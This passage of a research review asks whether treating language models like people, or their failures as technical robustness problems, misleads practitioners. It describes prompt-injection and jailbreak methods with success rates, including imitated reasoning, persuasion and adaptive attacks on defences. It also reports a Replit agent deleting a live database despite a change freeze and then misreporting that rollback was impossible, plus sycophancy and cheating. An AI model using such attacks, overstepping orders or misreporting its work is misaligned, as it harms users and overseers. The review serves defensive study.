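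Warning the models did little to stop the attack. The researchers told three of them to watch for manipulative messages, and for imitated reasoning in particular, then tested them on another set of harmful requests. The attack's success rate stayed at 96 per cent for one model and fell by 5 points for the other two, which had started at 97 and 88 per cent. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to recognise the attack.

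The adversarial-ML framing predicts this pattern better. To a person, the original and the reworded attack make the same argument, so the pair nearly fits the definition of an adversarial example. It doesn't fit exactly because rewording changes many things at once, and the new version may also have had a less confident tone.

### Role probes

These experiments suggest that the models took the text for their own reasoning, but do not measure whether they did. To measure this, Ye and colleagues built role probes. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates some property of the text, in this case its role, from the numbers inside a model.

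A probe trained on ordinary conversations might learn to detect questions, because text inside user tags tends to contain them. The researchers instead took passages of web text and put each one inside all five tags in turn. The words were identical, so the probe could distinguish the five versions only by the effect of the tag.

Let hₜ be the list of numbers that represents token t at a middle layer of the model. The probe turns it into five probabilities that add up to 1. One of them is what Ye and colleagues call Userness,

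Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ),

and the other roles have equivalent scores. Suppose that a token in a web page scores 0.80 for user, 0.15 for tool and 0.05 for everything else. Its tag marks it as outside data, but the model represents it much as it would represent the same token inside the user's tags.

The researchers first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85 per cent on average for the reasoning role, while the user's messages scored 3 per cent and the model's replies 5 per cent. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85 per cent for the reasoning role and 2 per cent for the user role.

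The probe had learned only the effect of tags, but it also responded to untagged text that sounded like reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in largely the same way, and that style outweighs the tags when the two conflict.

They found the same in four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they moved users' messages from 200 real conversations into tool tags, the messages kept an average Userness of 76 to 88 per cent and never scored above 20 per cent for the tool role.

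The system role depended on a different cue, position. The further into the context a passage came, the less it resembled system text, and inserting system tags made no difference. This may be why the later parts of long system prompts have less influence. Nothing about how people recognise an employer's instructions would predict this effect of position.

### From 2 to 70 per cent

The probe scores also predicted which attacks would work. Text that imitated the model's reasoning scored 79 per cent for the reasoning role, compared with 68 for the model's real reasoning and 29 for the reworded versions. When Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attacks by this score, 9 per cent succeeded in the lowest group and 90 per cent in the highest.

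A second test used ordinary prompt injection, in which a command on a web page is meant to make an agent send away a private file. The researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which attributed the command to the user. They measured Userness only on the words of the command. Over 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2 per cent in the lowest group to 70 per cent in the highest. The score comes from the input, before the model has written anything, so it can be used to predict whether an attack will succeed.

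Each framing is partly right. Adversarial machine learning suggests that a change people barely notice can decide the outcome, but not which change to look for. Which change matters depends on a social category, the identity of the speaker. Someone thinking about how people obey orders would at least have known to study who seems to be giving them.

People also misjudge who is speaking from surface cues, as the restaurant managers did when they took a caller for a police officer. Models can also mistake someone else's words for their own thoughts, which no manager would have done. A model that simply accepts a statement about who is speaking can fairly be called "credulous", if the word refers to its trust in the source of a command and not in the reasons given for it.

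Models can also misread the speaker when nobody is trying to deceive them. Ye and colleagues describe a known fault in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and sometimes later treats it as a real instruction. An agent could therefore give itself permission for an action that needed a person's approval.

### Cause or symptom?

A score can predict success without measuring its cause. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a home graphics card and got results in the same direction. He then tried to change the role representation directly, without altering the text.

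Mogford first pushed the model's internal numbers along the probe's reasoning direction. The probe's score changed, but the attacks' success rate hardly did. The method was too weak to show whether the score was only a symptom, because pushing the model along a direction chosen specifically to change compliance barely worked either. Next he replaced the internal representation of successful attacks with that of their reworded versions. Success fell from 75 to 25 per cent, but a random disturbance of the same size had the same effect.

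Two of Mogford's other findings count somewhat against role confusion as the cause. About 95 per cent of the internal difference between the original and reworded attacks lay outside the dimensions that the probe uses, and the probe no longer predicted which attacks succeeded once he held the style fixed. He tested only 16 harmful requests on one model and regards the question as open.

Charles Ye (charlescye on the forum LessWrong) agreed that the probe measures the consequences of role perception and does not identify its internal cause. His attempts to steer models this way gave promising but fragile results, so he bases the causal claim on the web-page experiment instead. The command in that experiment never changed, and the score was measured beforehand, so success could not have affected it. He argues that any hidden third factor that fits the results would have to be role identity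 or a part of it.

The last step is the weakest, because the text around a command can make it both resemble the user's words and stand out from the page. If models obeyed the command because it stood out, Userness would still rise along with success. Ye and colleagues found that Userness predicted success even among versions that named the same speaker, which rules out the simplest alternative explanations but not this one.

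In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared several internal measures on two other open models, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts for each. The table gives each measure's AUROC, which here is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt.

| Measure | Qwen3.6: successful attacks | Qwen3.6: failed attacks | Gemma 4: successful attacks | Gemma 4: failed attacks |
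|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained to detect injections | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, as role confusion predicts, although this version of the probe measured resemblance to system text instead of user text. The attention measure did better still, so misreading the speaker is probably not the whole explanation. The trained classifier detected failed attacks better than successful ones, perhaps because the most obvious attacks are easiest to detect and easiest for a model to refuse. The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording and type, which could explain some of these gaps.

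Some failures fit neither account. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether an agent had just encountered an injection. Gupta and Tembey cite the paper's analysis of 634 steps at which the probe had correctly detected one in Qwen3-8B. In 47 per cent of them, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but took no protective action, so it had not simply been persuaded that the request was safe. Similarly, a model in Tran's experiments adopted answers it rated as probably false. Dong and colleagues found the same internal signal in base models, so models seem to learn to recognise injections during pretraining, and post-training does not reliably make them act on that knowledge.

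### Perceiving roles or memorizing attacks

Ye and colleagues, following earlier work by Wang and colleagues, distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can perceive the role, recognising that the command comes from a web page and therefore has no authority. Or it can rely on memorized attacks, refusing a request for secret files because such requests were common in its safety training. Perceiving the role would protect the model however the command was worded, while memorization protects it only against attacks similar to those it has seen. This limit of memorization would explain why models with near-perfect scores on fixed tests have still failed against people who kept adapting their attacks.

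Memorization also has drawbacks. A model that cannot tell real reasoning from an imitation can defend itself only by distrusting both. Ye and colleagues report that leading models can now mostly resist the imitated reasoning, apparently in this way, by objecting that the text does not sound like their own thinking. Training a model to distrust reasoning therefore helps, but the model still judges by style. Its written reasoning also becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do, which makes the model harder to monitor.

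Defenders have done much better in more recent tests. Willison (2026) reports an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In a public challenge, some 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Opus 4.6 also failed. Neither result shows that these models perceive roles, because the models in the first ran in a mode that can also block dangerous actions, and the assistant in the second had explicit rules against obeying emails. Willison would still not rely on such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

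Several groups have tried to make models distinguish roles more reliably. Wu and colleagues attached a role signal to every token, so that the model would not have to infer the role from a distant tag. They reported average gains of up to 15.75 and 18.68 per cent in accuracy under attack on two benchmarks, which is useful but far from a solution. Wang and colleagues found a less visible problem, which is that a model trained to separate roles may learn where in the context instructions usually appear and use position as a substitute for the role. Ye suspects that models learn to infer speakers from style during pretraining, before they see any tags, which would make the habit hard to override later.

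Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's post *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), objects that even perfect tags would not end the problem, because people have always made mistakes in recognising roles, and fraud against them flourishes. He recommends treating prompt injection like social engineering and concentrating on limiting harm. Some attacks would probably also survive because an agent has to use what it reads, so a page that contains no instructions can still mislead it with a false price or a wrong account number. An agent that knew the text came from a web page would not obey it, but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

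## When has treating models like people misled practitioners?

People usually have to guess how a model will do on a new task from the few other tasks they have seen it do. They judge colleagues the same way, which works fairly well because human abilities tend to be correlated. An accountant who can value a company can almost certainly add up a column of figures, but a language model that can do the first may fail at the second.

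### Guessing from one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured such guesses. They describe how people make them with a human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), which is the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered another question, x′.

In their survey, respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two published benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Respondents did not revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to pick pairs that would prompt revisions. The researchers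 collected 18,972 examples.

BERT could predict whether people would revise their estimates on new pairs with an AUROC of 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. It predicted an average revision probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

People's guesses can make a better model less useful. Let h(x | f) be the share of the questions people give to model f that consists of question x, and let t be 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 otherwise. The model's success rate in use is

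Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

A benchmark's questions are fixed, so a model that can answer everything its rival can, and more, never scores lower. But when people use a model, they choose what to ask based on what they have seen it do.

Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can only do arithmetic and a second that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic and give it nothing else, so all its answers are right. The same user may conclude that the second model can do any mathematics. If the user gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable problems, a third of its answers are wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can.

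To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's confidence would match each model's answers. The score for one question is

y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is a person's confidence in the model. The number α sets how much wrong answers count. With α = 1, it describes a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, and with α = 99, one who relies on it only when at least 99 per cent confident. The table gives the total score as a share of the maximum, for four of the eight models.

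| Confidence needed | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and the lowest when wrong answers counted 99 times as much (α = 99), though the second gap is tiny. At that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and these figures imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 per cent chance of getting those questions right. BERT estimated each confidence value from a single earlier answer, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. All eight models are now old, so the ranking is of historical interest.

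The individual failures are easier to interpret. Llama-2 70B's correct calculation of an economic quantity made respondents more confident that it would get a basic arithmetic question right, but it got that question wrong. The model also tracked footballers through a series of position swaps, but failed on an almost identical problem.

### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

The survey alone cannot show that people judge models as they judge other people, because it did not compare guesses about models with guesses about people. Later studies tested the idea in other ways rather than repeating the survey. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) included the missing comparison. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of the study's 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, but how hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT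 solved it.

Participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. Their expectations fell with human difficulty about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a randomly chosen person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, although the two failures were equally informative about its general ability.

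In a second experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or the AI and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78 per cent of one set of problems and 23 per cent of the other, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both, so the best policy was to give the first set to humans and the second to the AI. The researchers gave the AI a name and had it type out its answers like a chatbot for one group, and described it as a black box to the other. By the end, 34 per cent of the chatbot group gave all the work to the AI and 55 per cent split it correctly. In the black-box group, the shares were 15 and 73 per cent. The groups had only 59 and 58 members, but the result suggests that a humanlike presentation is enough to make people worse at predicting where a model will fail.

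The same habit can make people reject a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives mostly useful advice on raising children. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw less human mistakes, 39 per cent chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw more human ones.

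A more recent experiment found less effect on what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 21 cents as errors rose from one to five. Errors on easy diagrams reduced bids by about one cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, although they reduced participants' stated expectations more. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see what the pattern is.

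People may still find it hard to learn a pattern that doesn't match human abilities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which people were good at using a person's performance on one task to predict their performance on another, but poor at doing the same for a language model.

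Researchers who use models as cheap substitutes for human participants make a similar inference, that a model which gives the same moral judgements as people on published scenarios will probably do so on new ones. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), the models' judgements diverged from people's when the scenarios were reworded, and similarity of wording predicted the models' responses better than similarity of meaning as judged by people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios. It also describes "potemkin understanding", in which a model can, for instance, define a metaphor correctly but cannot pick one out of a text, a combination nobody would think to test for in a person.

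### Generated apologies and confessions

In January 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok was generating sexualised images of women and girls without consent, several news organisations wrongly assumed that it could say what it had done wrong, as people usually can. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) recounts how the coverage followed a post from Grok's account that expressed deep regret, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. *Newsweek* reported that Grok had apologised, and CNBC reported that it was fixing lapses in its safeguards.

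xAI had made no such statement. Its press office had answered Reuters with three words, "legacy media lies". A user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology", and the post was the result. Reuters apparently took it for a fuller company statement, and other outlets adapted the Reuters story, which the agency later amended.

The journalists assumed that whoever apologises knows what happened and can speak for those responsible, so they expected that xAI was investigating and would act. The post was not evidence of either. Grok could not investigate its own safeguards, and its prompt called for an apology regardless of what the company was doing. Part of the mistake was an ordinary misjudgment of the source, because the post came from an official-looking account and read like a corporate statement.

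Ball describes a similar case in a lawsuit. Lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage accused Google of training Gemini on copyrighted books, and quoted a reply from Gemini that its training data included a particular novel. A person generally knows whether they have read a book, but a model's weights hold the effects of training and no list of what it was trained on, so it can produce such a reply whether or not it is true. The lawyers said they did not rely on the reply, because Gemini had also reproduced long passages of the books word for word. That is much better evidence, and it does not depend on what the model writes about itself.

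In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrote that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts, including a later one: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

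Lemkin had treated the agent like an engineer reporting on a system they had just worked on. An engineer would probably know how to restore the data, or at least say they were unsure, so Lemkin had reason to believe the data were gone. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide described rollback as covering database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the claim. He told Fortune (2025) that if he had known better, the agent would still have deleted the data, but he would have challenged what it told him.

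Lemkin and some reporters said that the agent had lied. Someone who lies knows the truth, but if Masad is right, the agent may have lacked the information. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", a word that Tom's Hardware and other outlets repeated. A manager might reassure or discipline an employee who panicked. Replit instead separated test databases from live ones, made the agent search the company's documentation and began work on a mode that would let it plan without changing anything. These measures reduce the risk whether or not the agent's claim that it panicked describes what happened inside the model.

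The order to freeze changes had also failed. An employee who understood such an order would almost always obey it, or at least ask before breaking it. Masad responded that the deletion "should never be possible", which treats the problem as one of permissions.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about their own behaviour with how they behaved in tests. The average agreement was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. The average behaviour of other models was a better predictor, with an agreement of 0.53. For cheating on tasks, the figures were 0.02 and 0.89. When a model received its own past results as examples, its predictions improved to 0.19, but an analyst with the same results reached 0.28. To predict what a model will do, it is therefore better to look at test results before asking the model, even though asking is often the natural first step with a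 person.

### Threats, tips and expert roles

Advice on writing prompts also borrows from how managers treat people, such as by offering rewards, warning of consequences and giving difficult work to experts. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when threatened. The Wharton lab that ran the persuasion experiments tested such advice in two further studies.

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested five models from OpenAI and Google on 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. They asked each question on its own and with each of eight added lines or short messages, and ran every combination 25 times. The additions included offers of a thousand-dollar tip and a trillion-dollar tip, a threat to report the model to human resources, and an email warning that developers would shut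 it down if it ever answered wrongly.

None of the additions to the prompt had a consistent effect. On the science questions, only five of 40 comparisons with the plain question were statistically significant, and the differences were small. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, adding a line about the question's importance to the user's career changed the score by 4 percentage points. The shutdown email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions because they replied to the email instead of answering. A story about a mother's cancer treatment and a billion-dollar reward raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost 10 points, but the other models showed no comparable gain.

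The effect on individual questions varied much more, with gains of up to 36 points and losses of up to 35. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question. Some of these swings are probably due to chance. With 25 answers to each version, a difference of 36 points would occasionally appear among hundreds of comparisons even if the added line had no effect.

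These results are compatible with the lab's persuasion results, in which social cues raised compliance considerably. The persuasion experiments measured whether a model would do something it was able to do, while these measured whether it could answer a hard question. Pressure can make a person try harder, but it does not supply missing knowledge of chemistry. The advice was therefore also based on an incomplete idea of how incentives work on people.

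Giving the model an expert role did little better. Developer guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended it, with prompts such as "You are a world-class Python developer." In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) compared expert roles with roles for people who know little. They tested six models on the same 198 science questions and on 300 others in engineering, law and chemistry. No expert role reliably improved any model's score on the science questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the other questions, five models showed no significant gain from any expert role, but the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained 8.9 points as an engineering expert.

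Playing someone ignorant had more effect on scores. o4-mini did worse on the science questions when it played a layperson, a young child or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, oddly, gained 9.8 points as a young child. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in about 10.6 of 25 attempts per question, usually because it said it lacked the expertise, as an economist might if asked a physics question.

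These results fit the account by Marks and colleagues, in which a model portrays a character. A role can make the model hide knowledge or refuse, as the character would, but it cannot give the model knowledge it lacks. Practitioners mistakenly expected assigning a role to work like hiring an expert. It is closer to casting an actor, who can play a physicist without being able to solve the equations.

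Roles may be useful for other purposes. Search Engine Journal describes another study in which roles improved tone and safety but made factual answers less accurate, and both effects were largest in the models best at following instructions. Lennart Meincke, who worked on both Wharton studies, told Knowledge at Wharton that when language models first came out, people expected personas to help a great deal, but that "it matters less today". All the models in the Wharton studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exceptions for particular models may not apply to current ones.

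### Human-centred assumptions in research

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that researchers have become too reliant on human comparisons. To measure how common such comparisons are, they counted anthropomorphic wording in more than 200,000 abstracts. Their method hides the word for the system in a sentence and asks a language model which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

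A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)].

If "he" and "she" together have a probability of 0.3 and "it" has 0.1, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A sentence with a positive score is classed as anthropomorphic, and so is any abstract that contains at least one such sentence.

Among computer science papers that mention a system, network or model, the share whose abstracts described it in human terms rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among papers on language models, the share rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent. The source paper's chart shows lower levels, none above 30 per cent, so the rise is more certain than the exact figures. In an older collection of papers on language technology, the share rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022.

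Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with the assumptions behind the words. They discuss five, and acknowledge that each has also been useful.

| Stage | Assumption | Where it helped | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Methods that resemble human thinking are best | Reasoning step by step in words | Reasoning in the model's internal numbers |
| Alignment | Models should reason about human values | Training on human feedback | Detailed rules for each role, with limits on outputs |
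| Evaluation | Tests for people also suit models | Standardised exams | Tests aimed at failures specific to models |
| Explaining behaviour | Humanlike output reflects humanlike intentions | Naming sycophancy and deception | Treating the output as a simulation |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Easy chat interfaces | Structured forms and guided steps |

The clearest case of a failure that human tests would miss comes from evaluation. Ibrahim and Cheng cite work by McCoy and colleagues, who started from the fact that models learn by predicting text and looked for failures that depend on how probable a task or an example is. They found such failures even in o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Someone writing an exam for people would have no reason to vary how common the wording of the right answer is.

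Ibrahim and Cheng also argue that a word can limit the remedies people consider. If a model is called "sycophantic", the obvious remedy is to tell it to be independent or assert itself. Experiments by Shapira and colleagues showed that measures against sycophancy can also make a model less willing to accept well-founded corrections. Someone who thinks of the model only as a flatterer might not check for this.

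The count of abstracts does not show that human comparisons have held research back. An author can write that a model "understands" a question and still use methods that don't assume it does. To show that such assumptions narrow research, one would need evidence that people neglected a promising method because it did not resemble human thinking. Ibrahim and Cheng give examples of alternatives, some of which work well, but researchers may have neglected them for other reasons, such as cost or the difficulty of checking reasoning that nobody can read.

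Categories from human psychology have also led researchers to effects they might otherwise have missed, since looking only at tokens gives no obvious reason to test for them. Meincke and colleagues took the persuasion techniques they studied from a book about people, and they see the results as a reason to involve social scientists in AI research. Gudjonsson's distinction between Yield and Shift resembles the difference Huang and Zhang later found between how models respond to opinions and how they respond to objections.

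A technique based on human thinking can work for a reason that has little to do with how people think. The idea of asking a model to think step by step came from how people solve problems, and it made models much better at complex tasks. Yet Ibrahim and Cheng cite evidence that worked examples made of random tokens can help as much as examples of sensible reasoning. They suggest the method works because it steers the model towards parts of its training data that contain worked solutions.

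## When has treating failures as a technical robustness problem misled practitioners?

Practitioners have also predicted wrongly by treating a model's failures as technical weaknesses. Some measured robustness to one kind of input and expected the result to hold for other kinds. Some expected training on a narrow task to change a model's behaviour only on that task.

### Changes too small to see

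By 2018 researchers had published dozens of defences for classifiers, mostly of images, against tiny changes to their inputs, and many presented this work as security research. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether real attackers rely on such changes.

Nearly all the papers used the same rules. The attacker receives a random input x with the correct label y, may add any change d smaller than a limit ε, and chooses

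d* = the change with ‖d‖ < ε that maximises L(x + d, y),

where L measures how wrong the classifier is. The defence is then scored on how often the classifier errs on x + d*. These rules assume that an attacker has to go unnoticed, and they imply that a classifier with a better score is more secure.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that attackers would need to fool with an undetectable change to its input, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but he can crop the picture because his viewers don't mind. Papers often gave the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. A vandal could knock the sign over instead, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

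They also tested a defence for a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken under the standard rules. It failed completely when they changed only the background and left the digit readable. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the model. A person would still read the same digit, so these images meet the condition h(x + d) = h(x), and it was a mistake to assume that d also had to be small.

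Many defences also increased errors on unaltered images, which helps an attacker who simply submits ordinary images until one fails. Suppose that a defence adds c to the error rate on ordinary inputs and removes b from the error rate under attack, and that a share p of inputs comes from attackers. It reduces errors overall only if

pb > (1 − p)c.

In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defence was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time, even though its benefit under attack was about 13 times the loss it caused when there was no attack.

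Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of the critique. He argued that ordinary test errors are a poor guide to security, which also depends on whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. He also defended the study of small changes to inputs as basic research. He and two colleagues originally intended this as a toy problem whose solution might generalise, but the best solutions did not seem to work against other kinds of attack.

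### Defences against nonsense

Some early defences for chat models reflected a similar mistake. To stop nonsense strings like those of Zou and colleagues, defenders built filters to catch improbable text, or made random edits to a prompt and checked whether the model's response changed. These methods suit attacks that depend on their exact characters.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, tested how well several defences withstood ordinary persuasive language. For each of 50 harmful requests, they had a model write new versions using 40 techniques from social science, until one version worked or they had gone through all the techniques ten times. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

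| Defence | Llama-2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Random insertions | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Random swaps | 92% | 76% | 80% |
| Randomly dropped tokens | 82% | 84% | 80% |
| Text split into different tokens | 24% | 62% | 76% |
| Rewording the prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% |

Random edits to Zeng and colleagues' prompts did little, presumably because an argument is still clear with a few typos in it. Rewording the prompts helped more, but GPT-4 still complied with 60 per cent of the requests. The team did not test filters for improbable text, because the prompts were fluent.

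Each request could involve up to 400 attempts, so these figures show how often a persistent attacker succeeds, not how often a single persuasive message does. Results also varied by developer. After three rounds, persuasion had succeeded on 88 per cent of requests to GPT-4 but on none to two early Claude models. Nonsense strings found on open models no longer worked on GPT-4 at all, perhaps because OpenAI had added protection after they were published. If so, OpenAI had fixed the known attack but left GPT-4 vulnerable to ordinary persuasion.

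The researchers then tried defences against persuasion, such as telling the model that it was not easily persuaded or having another model reduce each request to its core. These defences also helped against other kinds of attack. The two kinds of weakness may therefore overlap, even though defences designed to stop nonsense text did not work well against persuasion.

### Near-perfect scores on fixed tests

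Developers of later defences often tested them on published collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections. This assumes that past attacks are a fair sample of future ones. A model that has only memorized known attacks could pass such a test and still fail against new ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

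- Two defences relied on prompting, either by marking trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, and adapted ones more than 95 per cent.
- For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent.
- Four filters tried to detect hostile text. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent against the other.
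- One defence compared the model's actions with those in a second, hidden run. Attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with it.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the people collectively succeeded on all of them. This result contradicts another expectation from image research, where simple programs had found adversarial images far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers carried this automated approach over to language models, where it proved slow and unreliable. A defence could therefore withstand a standard automated attack and still fail against a creative person.

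The researchers gave attackers a lot of computing power because they were testing whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They acknowledge that filters may still be useful against casual attackers. But a near-zero score on a fixed test gave users almost no information about how a defence would fare against a determined attacker.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

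Experience with image classifiers can also lead people to overestimate the danger that an image made to jailbreak one vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, will jailbreak others. This seemed likely because adversarial images and nonsense strings had both transferred between models. An attacker could then develop an image on an open model and use it against a commercial one.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether images optimised to jailbreak one model also work on others, using more than 40 open models. Each image always jailbroke the model it was optimised for, and the same image worked with many different harmful requests. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision or language component with the original. An image optimised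 against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

The attack images transferred only between near-copies of the same model. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the replies were. In one test, two models began with identical weights and one received extra training data. An image made for the first model raised the second's score from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the first. Further training on the same data also weakened transfer. An image made to attack eight near-copies at once transferred strongly to another near-copy, unless that model's training had included an additional stage.

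These results agree with Chang and colleagues' finding that models built on the same base share particular jailbreaks. They support the general forecast that attacks transfer more readily between more similar models, but nobody could have used that forecast to predict how similar the models had to be. Sharing a whole component was not enough, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". They also stress that their failure to find transferable images does not prove that none exist.

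### A model that felt slightly off

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how good measurements can mislead a developer even when no attacker is involved. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and a trial with a small number of ordinary users. The company expected these checks to reveal any serious problem.

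The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

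The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

Human psychology was the better predictor here. One would expect some flattery from an employee whose pay depends on customers' applause, and Sharma and colleagues' findings about raters had pointed the same way. But people's impressions were not a reliable safeguard either. The trial users also judged how the model behaved towards them, and they liked it. The expert testers sensed a problem but didn't identify it. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements look good.

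### Insecure code and a change of character

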